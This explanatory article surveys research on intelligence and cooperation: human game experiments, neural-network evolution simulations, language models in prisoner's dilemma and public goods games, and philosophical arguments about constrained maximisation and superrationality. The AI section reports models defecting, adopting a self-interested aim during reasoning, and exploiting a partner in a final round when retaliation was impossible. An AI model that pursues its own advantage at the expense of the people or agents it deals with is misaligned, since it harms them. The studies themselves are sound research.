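The result held up in several statistical checks, but it comes from comparing universities rather than individuals. Students at high-scoring universities may also be richer or know each other better. Even if intelligence explains the pattern, the comparison can't show whether intelligent people cooperate more or whether anyone would cooperate more around them. The forum post *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* adds that the sample contains only students, who differ less from one university to another than people do in the wider population.

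### Splitting people by intelligence

A better test is to form groups that differ in intelligence but are otherwise similar. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, did this with 792 people at the University of Warwick. Participants took a Raven test, which measures reasoning by having people complete visual patterns, and came back two days later to play. For some sessions, the researchers separated higher scorers from lower scorers. For others, they split people by personality or mixed them.

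The researchers did not tell participants how they had formed the groups. When they later asked roughly 100 of the participants they had split by intelligence, only one or two guessed how it had been done.

Participants played one repeated game after another for 45 minutes, each with a new anonymous partner from their own group. In the main version, the payoffs were T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12, and the continuation probability was 0.75, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

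High-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. Cooperation then rose to 80–90% in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. The high scorers do not seem to have been kinder to begin with. When Proto and colleagues asked people whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, high and low scorers gave similar answers.

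### Why the groups drifted apart

A player who defected on a cooperative partner gained 2 points at once, but lost 69 on average if the partner then defected for the rest of the game. Low scorers were more likely to defect immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it.

Small differences in the rate of such lapses can add up quickly. Suppose two players cooperate in the first round of a four-round game, and each has a 2% chance of lapsing in every later round. They have an 89% chance of finishing without a lapse. If each has a 10% chance per round, this falls to 53%. Players who have met several defectors may then start the next game by defecting.

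The same experiment included other games, which help to test this explanation.

| Game | Chance of another round | Immediate gain from defecting on a cooperator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 75% | 2 | High scorers cooperated much more |
| Chicken | 75% | 4 | High scorers cooperated more |
| Stag hunt | 75% | None (a loss of 23) | Both groups soon cooperated |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 50% | 2 | Little cooperation in either group, except in one high-scoring session |

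People with low intelligence scores cooperated as reliably as high scorers in the stag hunt, so their trouble cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma probably came from the temptation to defect.

Lapses are only part of the explanation, because many low scorers also chose a poor strategy. After both groups had played the same number of rounds, about 43% of low scorers were always defecting, compared with 21% of high scorers. A low scorer who always defected could expect about 30 points per round, but could have expected about 37 by cooperating until the partner defected.

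Proto and colleagues also suggest that high scorers taught their partners to cooperate by punishing defection more consistently, but the evidence for this is weaker. Both groups nearly always answered defection with defection, and high scorers did so only slightly more often, if at all.

### When cooperation is riskier

The advantage of the high-scoring groups largely disappeared when the continuation probability was 0.5. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, but it was riskier. It was worth trying only if the partner was at least 38% likely to play grim trigger rather than always defect, compared with 16% when the continuation probability was 0.75.

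In the low-scoring sessions, cooperation fell from about 50% to very low levels. By the end of these sessions, always defecting earned about 8% more than conditional cooperation, so the 77% of players who always defected were making the better choice. Cooperation was not much higher in most high-scoring sessions. Proto and colleagues conclude that intelligent people do not cooperate unconditionally.

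This result excludes one of only four high-scoring sessions, a session in which cooperation rose. High scorers may sometimes come to cooperate even when it is risky, but four sessions are too few to tell how often.

### Mixing high and low scorers

Outside the laboratory, people seldom deal only with others of similar intelligence. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) therefore compared groups separated by intelligence with mixed groups. The 214 participants, in Heidelberg, played with the same payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.75.

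In the first 20 games, people in the low-scoring groups cooperated about 22% less often and earned about 5.6 fewer points than people in the mixed groups. People in the high-scoring groups cooperated about 10% more often and earned about 2.5 more points than people in the mixed groups. Mixing therefore helped low scorers more than it hurt high scorers and raised average earnings. After 20 games, the high-scoring groups no longer had a significant advantage over the mixed groups, but the low-scoring groups were still behind.

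Low-scoring groups in Heidelberg also learned to open with cooperation, though more slowly than the others. It therefore seems less likely that the Warwick result, where low-scoring groups stayed near 40%, reflects a fixed limit.

High scorers became less forgiving in mixed groups. After a partner defected while they cooperated, they were less likely to cooperate than when they played only with other high scorers. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players sometimes lose track of their own strategy. The more often players make such mistakes, the better harsh strategies do, including defecting in every round.

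This seems to conflict with the usual advice to be generous when mistakes are common. In an earlier experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, players did become more lenient when the experimenters randomly changed some moves. Proto and colleagues suggest that people may forgive an error their partner could not have prevented, because punishing it would not make the partner more careful.

### When players know who scored higher

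In those experiments, players had to judge their partners by how they played. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when players know each other's scores. In the prisoner's dilemma part of the study, 100 people played with the same payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.75. In half the sessions, each player saw their own Raven score and roughly where their partner's score lay.

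By the tenth game, players who had this information were about 15 percentage points less likely to start by cooperating, though the gap narrowed later in the session. In Warwick, telling players their own score and the group's average had made no visible difference, so the effect may have come from knowing about a particular partner.

Lambrecht and colleagues attribute the fall to the higher scorer in each pair, who may have expected the other player to defect or hoped to exploit someone who would cooperate regardless. But higher scorers earned no more in opening rounds than they did without the information, while lower scorers more often cooperated when their partner defected.

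However, the evidence that only the higher scorers changed their behaviour is thin. The estimated odds of opening with cooperation fell by 78% for higher scorers and by 66% for lower scorers. The estimate for lower scorers was too uncertain to be statistically significant, but it was not much smaller than the estimate for higher scorers.

The researchers also used a game with two ways to coordinate, each favouring a different player. If the players failed to coordinate, both got nothing. When the favoured player got 48 and the other got 25, higher scorers who knew they were the cleverer player pushed harder for the outcome they preferred, but they gave way more often when the other player would get only 12.

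### Can cooperation make intelligence evolve?

Cooperation may also be one reason intelligence exists. Brains use a lot of energy, so a larger one has to bring some benefit. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) simulated populations of 50 individuals, each controlled by a small artificial neural network. Everyone played a repeated game with everyone else, and those with higher payoffs had more offspring. Some populations played a prisoner's dilemma and others the snowdrift game, which has the payoffs of chicken.

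The researchers measured a network's intelligence by its number of neurons and applied a small penalty for each one. A network with no neurons for processing information could only repeat its first move. Larger networks could base their moves on earlier rounds, and many evolved strategies similar to tit for tat.

In the prisoner's dilemma, extra neurons helped most when cooperation was starting to spread, because a network that could tell cooperators from defectors could work with the cooperators and avoid being exploited by the defectors. Once cooperation was common, simple networks that always cooperated also did well. As these networks spread, defectors exploited them, and cooperation collapsed until the cycle began again.

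Some networks learned to cooperate at first and defect later, which gave an advantage to networks that were better at detecting this strategy. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) also links cooperation to the evolution of deceit.

Whether intelligence then raised or lowered cooperation is disputed. McNally and colleagues report that more intelligent populations cooperated less on average in the prisoner's dilemma and slightly more in the snowdrift game. In both games, more intelligent populations also showed greater extremes of cooperation. PhilGoetz (2012) objected in *Intelligence as a bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the paper's graph shows average cooperation falling in both games. The statistical test ranked the results and ignored the size of the differences, so many tiny increases could outweigh a few large falls. PhilGoetz compared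 intelligence to pollution, which can benefit one person while harming everyone else. A commenter, gwern, replied that evidence from humans makes intelligence look more like vaccination, which also benefits others.

In the snowdrift game, the disputed relationship between intelligence and cooperation is negligible, with a rank correlation of 0.009 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It was statistically significant only because the simulations ran for 500,000 generations in total. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation was −0.23, a real but modest tendency for cooperation to fall as intelligence rose.

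This decline is also weak evidence about people, because mistakes arise differently in the model than they seem to in humans. In the simulation, networks that responded to their partners made more random errors than networks that always did the same thing. Extra neurons allowed more complicated plans but didn't necessarily make a network better at carrying them out. In the human experiments, people with higher scores made fewer errors, which was a large part of their advantage.

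The simulation also kept the payoffs fixed, so clever networks could not make cooperation more productive. *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans* (Dos Santos and West, 2018) proposes that human cooperation began among relatives and that growing intelligence then increased its returns, which could explain how it survived in larger groups of unrelated people.

### Skill at cooperating and willingness to cooperate

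A person may cooperate because it benefits them or because they care about the other player. Agreeableness, a trait that psychologists measure with questionnaires, is closer to the second motive. It includes altruism, trust and a preference for cooperating. At Warwick, the more agreeable groups were about 10% more likely than the less agreeable ones to cooperate in the first round. Cooperation then rose in both, and the long-run difference was small.

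Agreeable people were more willing to cooperate at first, before they knew how others would behave, but less agreeable people caught up, presumably because they learned that cooperating benefited them. Intelligence, by contrast, made no clear difference at the start but a large difference later.

Groups of more conscientious people cooperated less, although conscientiousness includes self-discipline and a sense of duty, which might seem likely to help people keep to a cooperative strategy. In these groups, 31% of members began by always defecting, compared with 12% in the less conscientious groups. Proto and colleagues attribute this to caution, another component of the trait, because a cautious person may defect to avoid being the only one to cooperate. They describe the effect as temporary. One session accounted for much of it, and it was smaller and not statistically significant when people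 of all kinds played together.

None of these results shows who would cooperate against their own interest. In every version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at Warwick, the continuation probability was far above the 0.08 needed for a cooperative equilibrium, so a selfish player with a cooperative partner did best by cooperating too. High scorers were better at finding that equilibrium and staying in it. In a single round, where no such equilibrium exists, understanding the payoffs better would only make it clearer that defecting earns more.

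Experiments without repeated play give mixed evidence. Proto and colleagues describe a study by Burks and colleagues in which one player could send money to another, who then chose how much to give back. A selfish second player would return nothing, so a selfish first player should send nothing. People with higher intelligence scores sent more than others. As second players, they returned more to those who had trusted them and less to those who had not. This suggests that intelligent people may reciprocate even when doing so brings no future gain.

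Palacios-Huerta and Volij found a less encouraging pattern in the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass and let the pot grow. Both would do better if they kept passing for a while, but backward induction from the last turn implies that the first player should end the game immediately. People who were good at backward induction played closer to this prediction. Lambrecht and colleagues note that laboratory participants also did so when their opponents were professional chess players. If rivals in a technology race can foresee the last round, those who think furthest ahead may defect first.

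## Do AI models that reason more cooperate less?

Researchers can repeat an experiment on a language model with more or less reasoning, whereas they can't make a person cleverer and test them again. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In single-round games run in early 2025, they usually cooperated less than models that answered at once. Later experiments suggest that this finding is incomplete. Many recent models defect in a single round with or without extra reasoning, but cooperate when they can expect to benefit from doing so.

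### Spontaneous giving and calculated greed

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in games, with 100 trials of each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other player, who receives double. In the public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which the experimenters double and split equally among all four.

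| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (December 2024) | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | The same model with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

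Only the Claude comparison uses the same model with reasoning on and off, and cooperation barely fell with reasoning on. The models in the other pairs may differ in more than reasoning.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps before it chose. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. But in one trial they describe, the last step was to "ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not given the model a goal. Some of the fall may therefore come from a selfish aim that was introduced during the reasoning.

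More reasoning does not always make a model give less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of each model played 15 rounds of a public goods game in which they could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Most of the reasoning models gave less than the other models. But OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) gave 9.3 of its 20 tokens per round at the low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. It also earned least at the high setting, about 37 tokens per round, compared with the 40 it would have earned if every copy had free-ridden. Punishment probably explains the loss, since each token spent on it destroys three more.

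### The prisoner's dilemma in miniature

In Li and Shirado's public goods game, each 100 points contributed returns 50 to every player. Contributing therefore costs the contributor 50 points and gives the other three 150 between them. Suppose four people each send a model to play one round for them, and the models contribute at the rates in the table above. One person can then expect these points:

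| | The others send GPT-4o | The others send o1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Send GPT-4o** | 196 | 82 |
| **Send o1** | 234 | 120 |

Choosing which model to send is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each of the four players earns 38 more points by sending o1 instead of GPT-4o, whatever the others send, but each gets 120 points if all four send o1 and 196 if all four send GPT-4o.

Li and Shirado also tested groups of four models over ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, groups of o1 earned 740, and mixed groups earned less the more copies of o1 they contained. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, which is almost automatic because a player who gives less keeps more.

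A player that switches to o1 may finish ahead of its partners without earning more than before, because the partners can react. GPT-4o contributed less over time when playing with o1, while o1 contributed more. In groups with two of each, contributions started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. The prompts told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that there would be ten rounds, so this is a weak test of whether o1 can recognise the long-run value of cooperation.

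### Do the models understand the game?

A model may cooperate because it fails to work out that defecting gives a higher payoff. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with a harmony game, where defecting never gives a higher payoff. Three older models without reasoning (2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time. Three reasoning models from late 2025 and early 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) always cooperated.

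In the main experiment, the models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Each partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation, played a generous or an extortionate strategy, and showed a face that reacted to each result. For example, a competitive partner looked happy after exploiting the model.

The newer models did not cooperate less overall. On average, they cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Reputation also affected how much they cooperated. The faces had influenced the older models but had no significant overall effect on the newer ones.

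The newer models differed most in the last round against a generous partner, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3 Flash's choice depended on the partner's reputation and expression. All three were reasoning models, so reasoning alone did not determine whether they cooperated in that round.

de Melo and colleagues warn that the two groups also differ in training data, size and safety training. When they set the newer models to minimal reasoning, those models still cooperated in the harmony game, with a single exception. Their better understanding therefore seems to come partly from training rather than from the time they spend on each choice.

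### How long will the game last?

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments against tit for tat and other classic strategies. They told the models the probability that a match would end after each round. With the payoffs they used (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), joint cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

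| Chance of another round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Cooperation by GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini stopped cooperating when, in theory, a selfish player should, whereas GPT-4o-mini became more cooperative. In a sample of the models' explanations from the shortest game, 146 of Gemini's 148 mentioned how long play might last, compared with three of GPT-4o-mini's ten.

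Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. Reasoning also may not explain why Google's newer model cooperated less than OpenAI's, because the companies' older models differed in the same way and neither was a reasoning model. When the chance of another round was 90%, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 63% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 81%.

They argue that the models' memory of textbooks cannot explain the results, because the models faced unfamiliar opponents and matches of uncertain length. But a model could have learned from textbooks that defecting is the better strategy when a match is likely to end soon, and then applied that lesson to a new opponent.

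### Does the wording decide?

A textbook game is harder to recognise when it is presented as a story. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, including one in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. In the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models cooperated 47% of the time on average. Rates varied widely even among three models released in November 2025, from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Across all the games, the study found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

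The models chose defection, the equilibrium move, 91% of the time on average when they saw only the payoffs, without the stories. This may be partly because a bare payoff matrix is easy to recognise. But the stories also mention harm to people outside the game, which the payoffs leave out, so a model that takes this harm into account has less reason to cooperate without the story.

Earlier models were also sensitive to wording. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on the social setting in the prompt, such as diplomacy or a casual friendship.

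Stating a goal in the prompt can also change how much a model cooperates. In the collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues ran, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (mid-2026) normally gave about 20 of its 40 units whether the chance of disaster was 10% or 90%. When the prompt said that only its own cash payoff mattered, it gave 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%, so the selfish instruction reduced its giving only when the risk was too low to justify contributing. Most of the other models still didn't adjust their giving to the risk under this prompt, even though two of them could usually identify which strategy paid more.

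GPT-5.6 Luna is the newest model in these experiments, so their results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Is defection just correct reasoning?

Defecting in a single-round prisoner's dilemma is correct for a player that cares only about its own points, so the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o to o1 might show better reasoning rather than worse motives. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and found that the recent ones consistently defected in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning.

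*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would still defect if they had a selfish reason to cooperate. Of nine models released between 2024 and 2026, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time in the ordinary game. The researchers then told each model how similar its decisions were to the other player's, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models switched to full cooperation at a similarity somewhere between 60% and 80%.

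Suppose T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and a model treats its similarity to the other player, b, as the probability that both will make the same choice. If it assumes that the other player will otherwise defect, the expected payoff is 2b for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%. If it assumes that the other player will otherwise do the opposite, the threshold is 75%. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

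The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and seldom the joint total, which suggests that many cooperated out of self-interest. But calculation can't explain all the results, because Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise, and Claude's cooperation peaked at a similarity of 80% and fell to zero at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level.

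Correct reasoning about a prisoner's dilemma also doesn't explain why models fail to cooperate in the stag hunt, where the better reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. In Cobben and colleagues' stag hunt scenarios, GPT-5.2 cooperated only 31% of the time, even though it was playing against itself. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 85% of the stag hunts but only 18% of the prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-5.2 may have defected to avoid the risk of being the only cooperator, while Gemini mainly defected where defection had the higher payoff.

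### What training changes

Li and Shirado suggest that models give spontaneously because developers train them on human feedback. They also suggest that models become greedy when they reason because AI reasoning techniques grew partly out of work on games such as poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss. The evidence for the first explanation is mixed. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of small open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers.

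In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player could pay to help two others, the untrained versions cooperated about 54% of the time. Cooperation fell to about 14% after training on example answers, and to about 10% after a second stage of training on preferences or rewards. Most of the decline therefore came before the second stage, which Li and Shirado credit with making models generous.

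The untrained models, however, cooperated at nearly the same rate no matter how much good their help did, which looks more like guessing than good judgment. The trained models responded more to payoffs in most of the games. Across six games, showing the trained models 40 earlier rounds instead of two also lowered their cooperation by 8 to 11 percentage points, compared with about one point for the untrained models. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, whose training may have different effects.

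### Which models would spread?

If people keep the models that score highest, a model can spread by outscoring its partners even if it lowers the group's total score. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest game, successful players multiplied from one phase to the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 2 of the 24 places to 16, and GPT-4o-mini died out. The other eight places went to a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting. Players like these earn about 1 point a round from each other, while steady cooperators would earn 3.

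Huynh and colleagues found a similar conflict in groups of six. When the risk of disaster was 90%, groups of models selected for their earnings would reach the safety target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups picked at random.

Selection does not always favour defectors. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the highest-earning half of a population survived each generation and advised its successors. Cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among copies of GPT-4o.

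Cooperation also depends on the rules of the game. Tewolde and colleagues let models sign contracts that paid players for cooperating, or delegate their decision to a mediator that acted according to how many players had delegated. Both increased cooperation more than repeating the game did, and repetition lost much of its effect when partners varied. Under these rules, selecting models for their individual earnings increased cooperation.

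However, agreements need to suit the game. In Cobben and colleagues' chicken scenarios, both sides went straight, with disastrous results, 6% of the time without an agreement. That rose to 26% when the prompt included an exchange of messages and 38% when it included a contract, because models often went straight after learning that the other side would swerve.

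## Can it be rational to be disposed to cooperate?

In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, two players who each choose the action with the higher payoff both end up with P. In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) argued that self-interested people can do better by acquiring a cooperative disposition. They then cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate, even when defecting would give them a higher payoff. This makes others willing to cooperate with them, and they may gain more from that than they lose by not defecting.

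David Hume described the problem in the eighteenth century, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two neighbours grow corn, and one field ripens a day before the other. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together. But once the first field is harvested, its owner has nothing to gain by helping with the second. The second farmer foresees this and doesn't help with the first field, so both lose their harvests. If the second farmer had known that the first always repaid help, they would have harvested both fields.

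### When does the disposition pay?

Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the highest payoff, given what others will do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate and defects against everyone else.

If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers get R from each other and P from the rest, while straightforward maximisers always get P. If nobody can see anyone else's disposition, straightforward maximisers do better, because they can exploit every constrained maximiser they meet. Gauthier thinks real people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their disposition better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

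Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's calculation for this case. Exploitation is worth 0 to the victim (S), joint defection u' (P), joint cooperation u'' (R) and successful defection 1 (T). Three probabilities matter:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
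- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser trusts a straightforward one and is exploited.

Both kinds of people can expect u' from an ordinary meeting. A constrained maximiser sometimes gains by cooperating and sometimes loses by trusting the wrong person, for an expected payoff of

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straightforward maximiser sometimes gains by exploiting someone, and expects

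u' + rq(1 − u').

The first is larger when

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')].

The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects what constrained maximisers lose to cheats, which matters more when there are few cooperators to offset these losses.

If u' is 1/3 and u'' is 2/3, the right-hand side is 1 + 1/r. Constrained maximisers then need p to be more than twice q even when nearly everyone is like them, more than three times q when half the population is, and more than eleven times q when only a tenth is.

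To see how well people would have to judge each other, suppose each constrained maximiser independently judges a partner correctly with the same probability, whichever kind the partner is. Two of them recognise each other only if both judge correctly, so p is the square of that probability.

| Chance of judging correctly | p | q | p/q | Share of cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.30 | 1.6 | The disposition never pays |
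| 80% | 0.64 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.10 | 8.1 | 14% |

Gauthier accepts that constraint can look irrational to people who are bad at judging sincerity, but he says the irrationality lies in failing to develop that skill.

A constrained maximiser should also insist on roughly fair terms. When two states are choosing whether to build a weapon, each gets a payoff of 3 if both build it, and they get 12 in total if neither does. If one state is known to accept anything above 3, its rival may offer it 3.5 and keep 8.5.

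In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) argues that Gauthier's calculation works only for one person entering a population of people who follow fixed rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose, and the choice resembles a stag hunt. With 80% accuracy, people should become constrained maximisers if they expect more than 45% of others to do so, but not if they expect fewer. In this example, a population of constrained maximisers would be stable, as Gauthier claims, but so would a population of straightforward maximisers.

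### Does a rational disposition make the act rational?

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh divides the argument into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate, because it brings the highest payoff a person can realistically get. Second, it is rational to act on the disposition once one has it. Most of the philosophical dispute concerns the second step. The farmer whose corn is already in the barn may be glad that he seemed trustworthy, but he would still gain by staying at home today.

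In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gives a counterexample in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that temporarily makes him so irrational that threats don't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not, so Parfit concludes that "rationality and rightness cannot be inherited in this way."

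Parfit grants that self-interested people should become trustworthy if it would benefit them. Under a theory of self-interest, people can have reason to acquire a disposition that sometimes leads them to act against their interest. But a person who can still reconsider may decide that keeping a promise is irrational and break it. Others who foresee this will not trust that person, so the disposition has to last even when the person reconsiders.

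*Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 2009) discusses one way a disposition to cooperate could be rational. A resolute person chooses the best plan as a whole and then carries it out without re-evaluating each step. People who can do this have more plans open to them, including plans that need a partner's trust. A constrained maximiser will cooperate even in the last round of a game. If both players would do so, backward induction can't begin, because it starts from defection in the last round.

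Gauthier later narrowed his claim, arguing in a 1994 article that people should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never made it. A farmer who repays a day's help passes this test, because a harvest is worth more than a day's work. A government that retaliates after its nuclear threat fails to deter an attack does not, because it ends up worse off than if it had never made the threat. But the test does not explain why the farmer should compare repaying the help to losing the harvest, which can no longer happen, rather than to staying at home, which is still an option.

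Gauthier also says little about how anyone would acquire the disposition, as *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) points out. Upbringing and habit are the obvious candidates, and some philosophers have proposed biological means.

### Has the game changed?

Ken Binmore objects that arguments like Gauthier's replace the prisoner's dilemma with a different game. If the two states can see each other's dispositions, and each chooses its disposition first, their payoffs become:

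| | B is constrained | B is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **A is constrained** | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| **A is straightforward** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The payoffs of 8 and 0 no longer occur, because a constrained state will not cooperate with a rival it can see is going to defect. A state never does worse by being constrained here, and may do better. Binmore is right that this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and that defection still dominates in the original game.

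But people who can partly read each other may really be in the larger game. Binmore doubts that they are, because the argument requires them to bind themselves in advance and show others that they have. The dispute is therefore partly factual, since it depends on how well real parties can do both.

According to Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gauthier used the game in 1967 to model how morality can have seemingly contradictory properties, but by 1986 it had become a problem for his view that moral behaviour is individually rational.

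### Changing the situation or changing the people

Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone follows it successfully, they all do worse by its standards than if no one did. The self-interest theory is self-defeating in this way in a prisoner's dilemma. Parfit doesn't think this refutes it as a theory of what is rational for one person, since each player who follows it still does the best they can given what the other does.

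He thinks the problem is more serious for morality, which is meant to guide everyone together. Suppose each of two parents can either save their own child from a small harm or save the other's child from a larger one. If both put their own child first, as ordinary morality seems to require, both children suffer the larger harm.

Parfit divides the solutions into political and moral ones. Political solutions change the situation by making defection impossible or worse for the defector. Moral solutions change what people want to do. People might become trustworthy, so that each can promise to cooperate if the others promise too. They might also become reluctant to free-ride, follow Kant in doing only what they could rationally will everyone to do, or become more altruistic.

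Even partial altruism can make cooperation rational. Suppose each of the two states gives its rival's payoff some fraction of the weight it gives its own. If that fraction is below one third, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. Between one third and 0.6, they are in a stag hunt. Above 0.6, each state does better by its own values if it forgoes the weapon, whatever the other does. Such a state would not need to predict what its rival will do, but a selfish rival could exploit it.

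These motives do seem to vary among people. In the Warwick experiments, for example, more agreeable groups began by cooperating somewhat more often.

### Cooperating because the other player thinks alike

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that players can cooperate without knowing anything about each other except that they are all rational. In 1983 he invited twenty friends to play a single-round prisoner's dilemma for real money and asked them not to consult anyone. Each friend made one choice, which counted against all nineteen others, with payoffs of T = $5, R = $3, P = $1 and S = $0. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

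Hofstadter argued that correct reasoning leads everyone to the same answer. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 if they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. Rational players in the same situation will therefore all cooperate or all defect. Since each prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, they should cooperate. He called players who recognise this "superrational".

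Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, including one who decided by flipping a coin. Each defector therefore got $43 and each cooperator $15. Robert Axelrod, who had run the tournaments that tit for tat won, defected because he saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

These results show how risky it is to assume that others will reason the same way, though they do not refute the argument. With Hofstadter's payoffs, a player who treats their own choice as evidence of another player's should cooperate only if the chance that the two choices match is above 5/7, or about 71%. Hofstadter called his view "a statement of faith that reasoning is universal", as quoted in the LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality*.

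Philosophers disagree about whether to cooperate even with a perfect copy of oneself. The dispute resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. People who take only the closed box leave richer on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But the closed box's contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. Sidney Nagel, one of Hofstadter's friends, defected for much the same reason. He could not see how his choice would affect what anyone else did.

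Hofstadter thought the United States and the Soviet Union were nearly interchangeable but did not realize it. His argument needs more than a general resemblance, though. Fourny (2017) connects superrationality with a formal theory of players whose choices depend on each other, but only for symmetric games, in which the players face the same choices and payoffs. A leader and a laggard in a technology race do not face the same choices and payoffs. The superpowers did not always choose alike either, since the Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume testing during the nuclear test moratorium.

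### Emotions that others can see

The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can make people keep commitments they would break if they only calculated their own interest. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason to be honest even when nobody would find out. Someone who angers easily will punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Others can often detect these feelings, because people have trouble controlling their blushes, voices and some facial expressions. This would give people a way to acquire a cooperative disposition and show it, which Gauthier's account lacks.

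Frank expected some cheats to remain, because if nearly everyone were honest, people would stop checking each other's honesty, and those who could fake it would do well.

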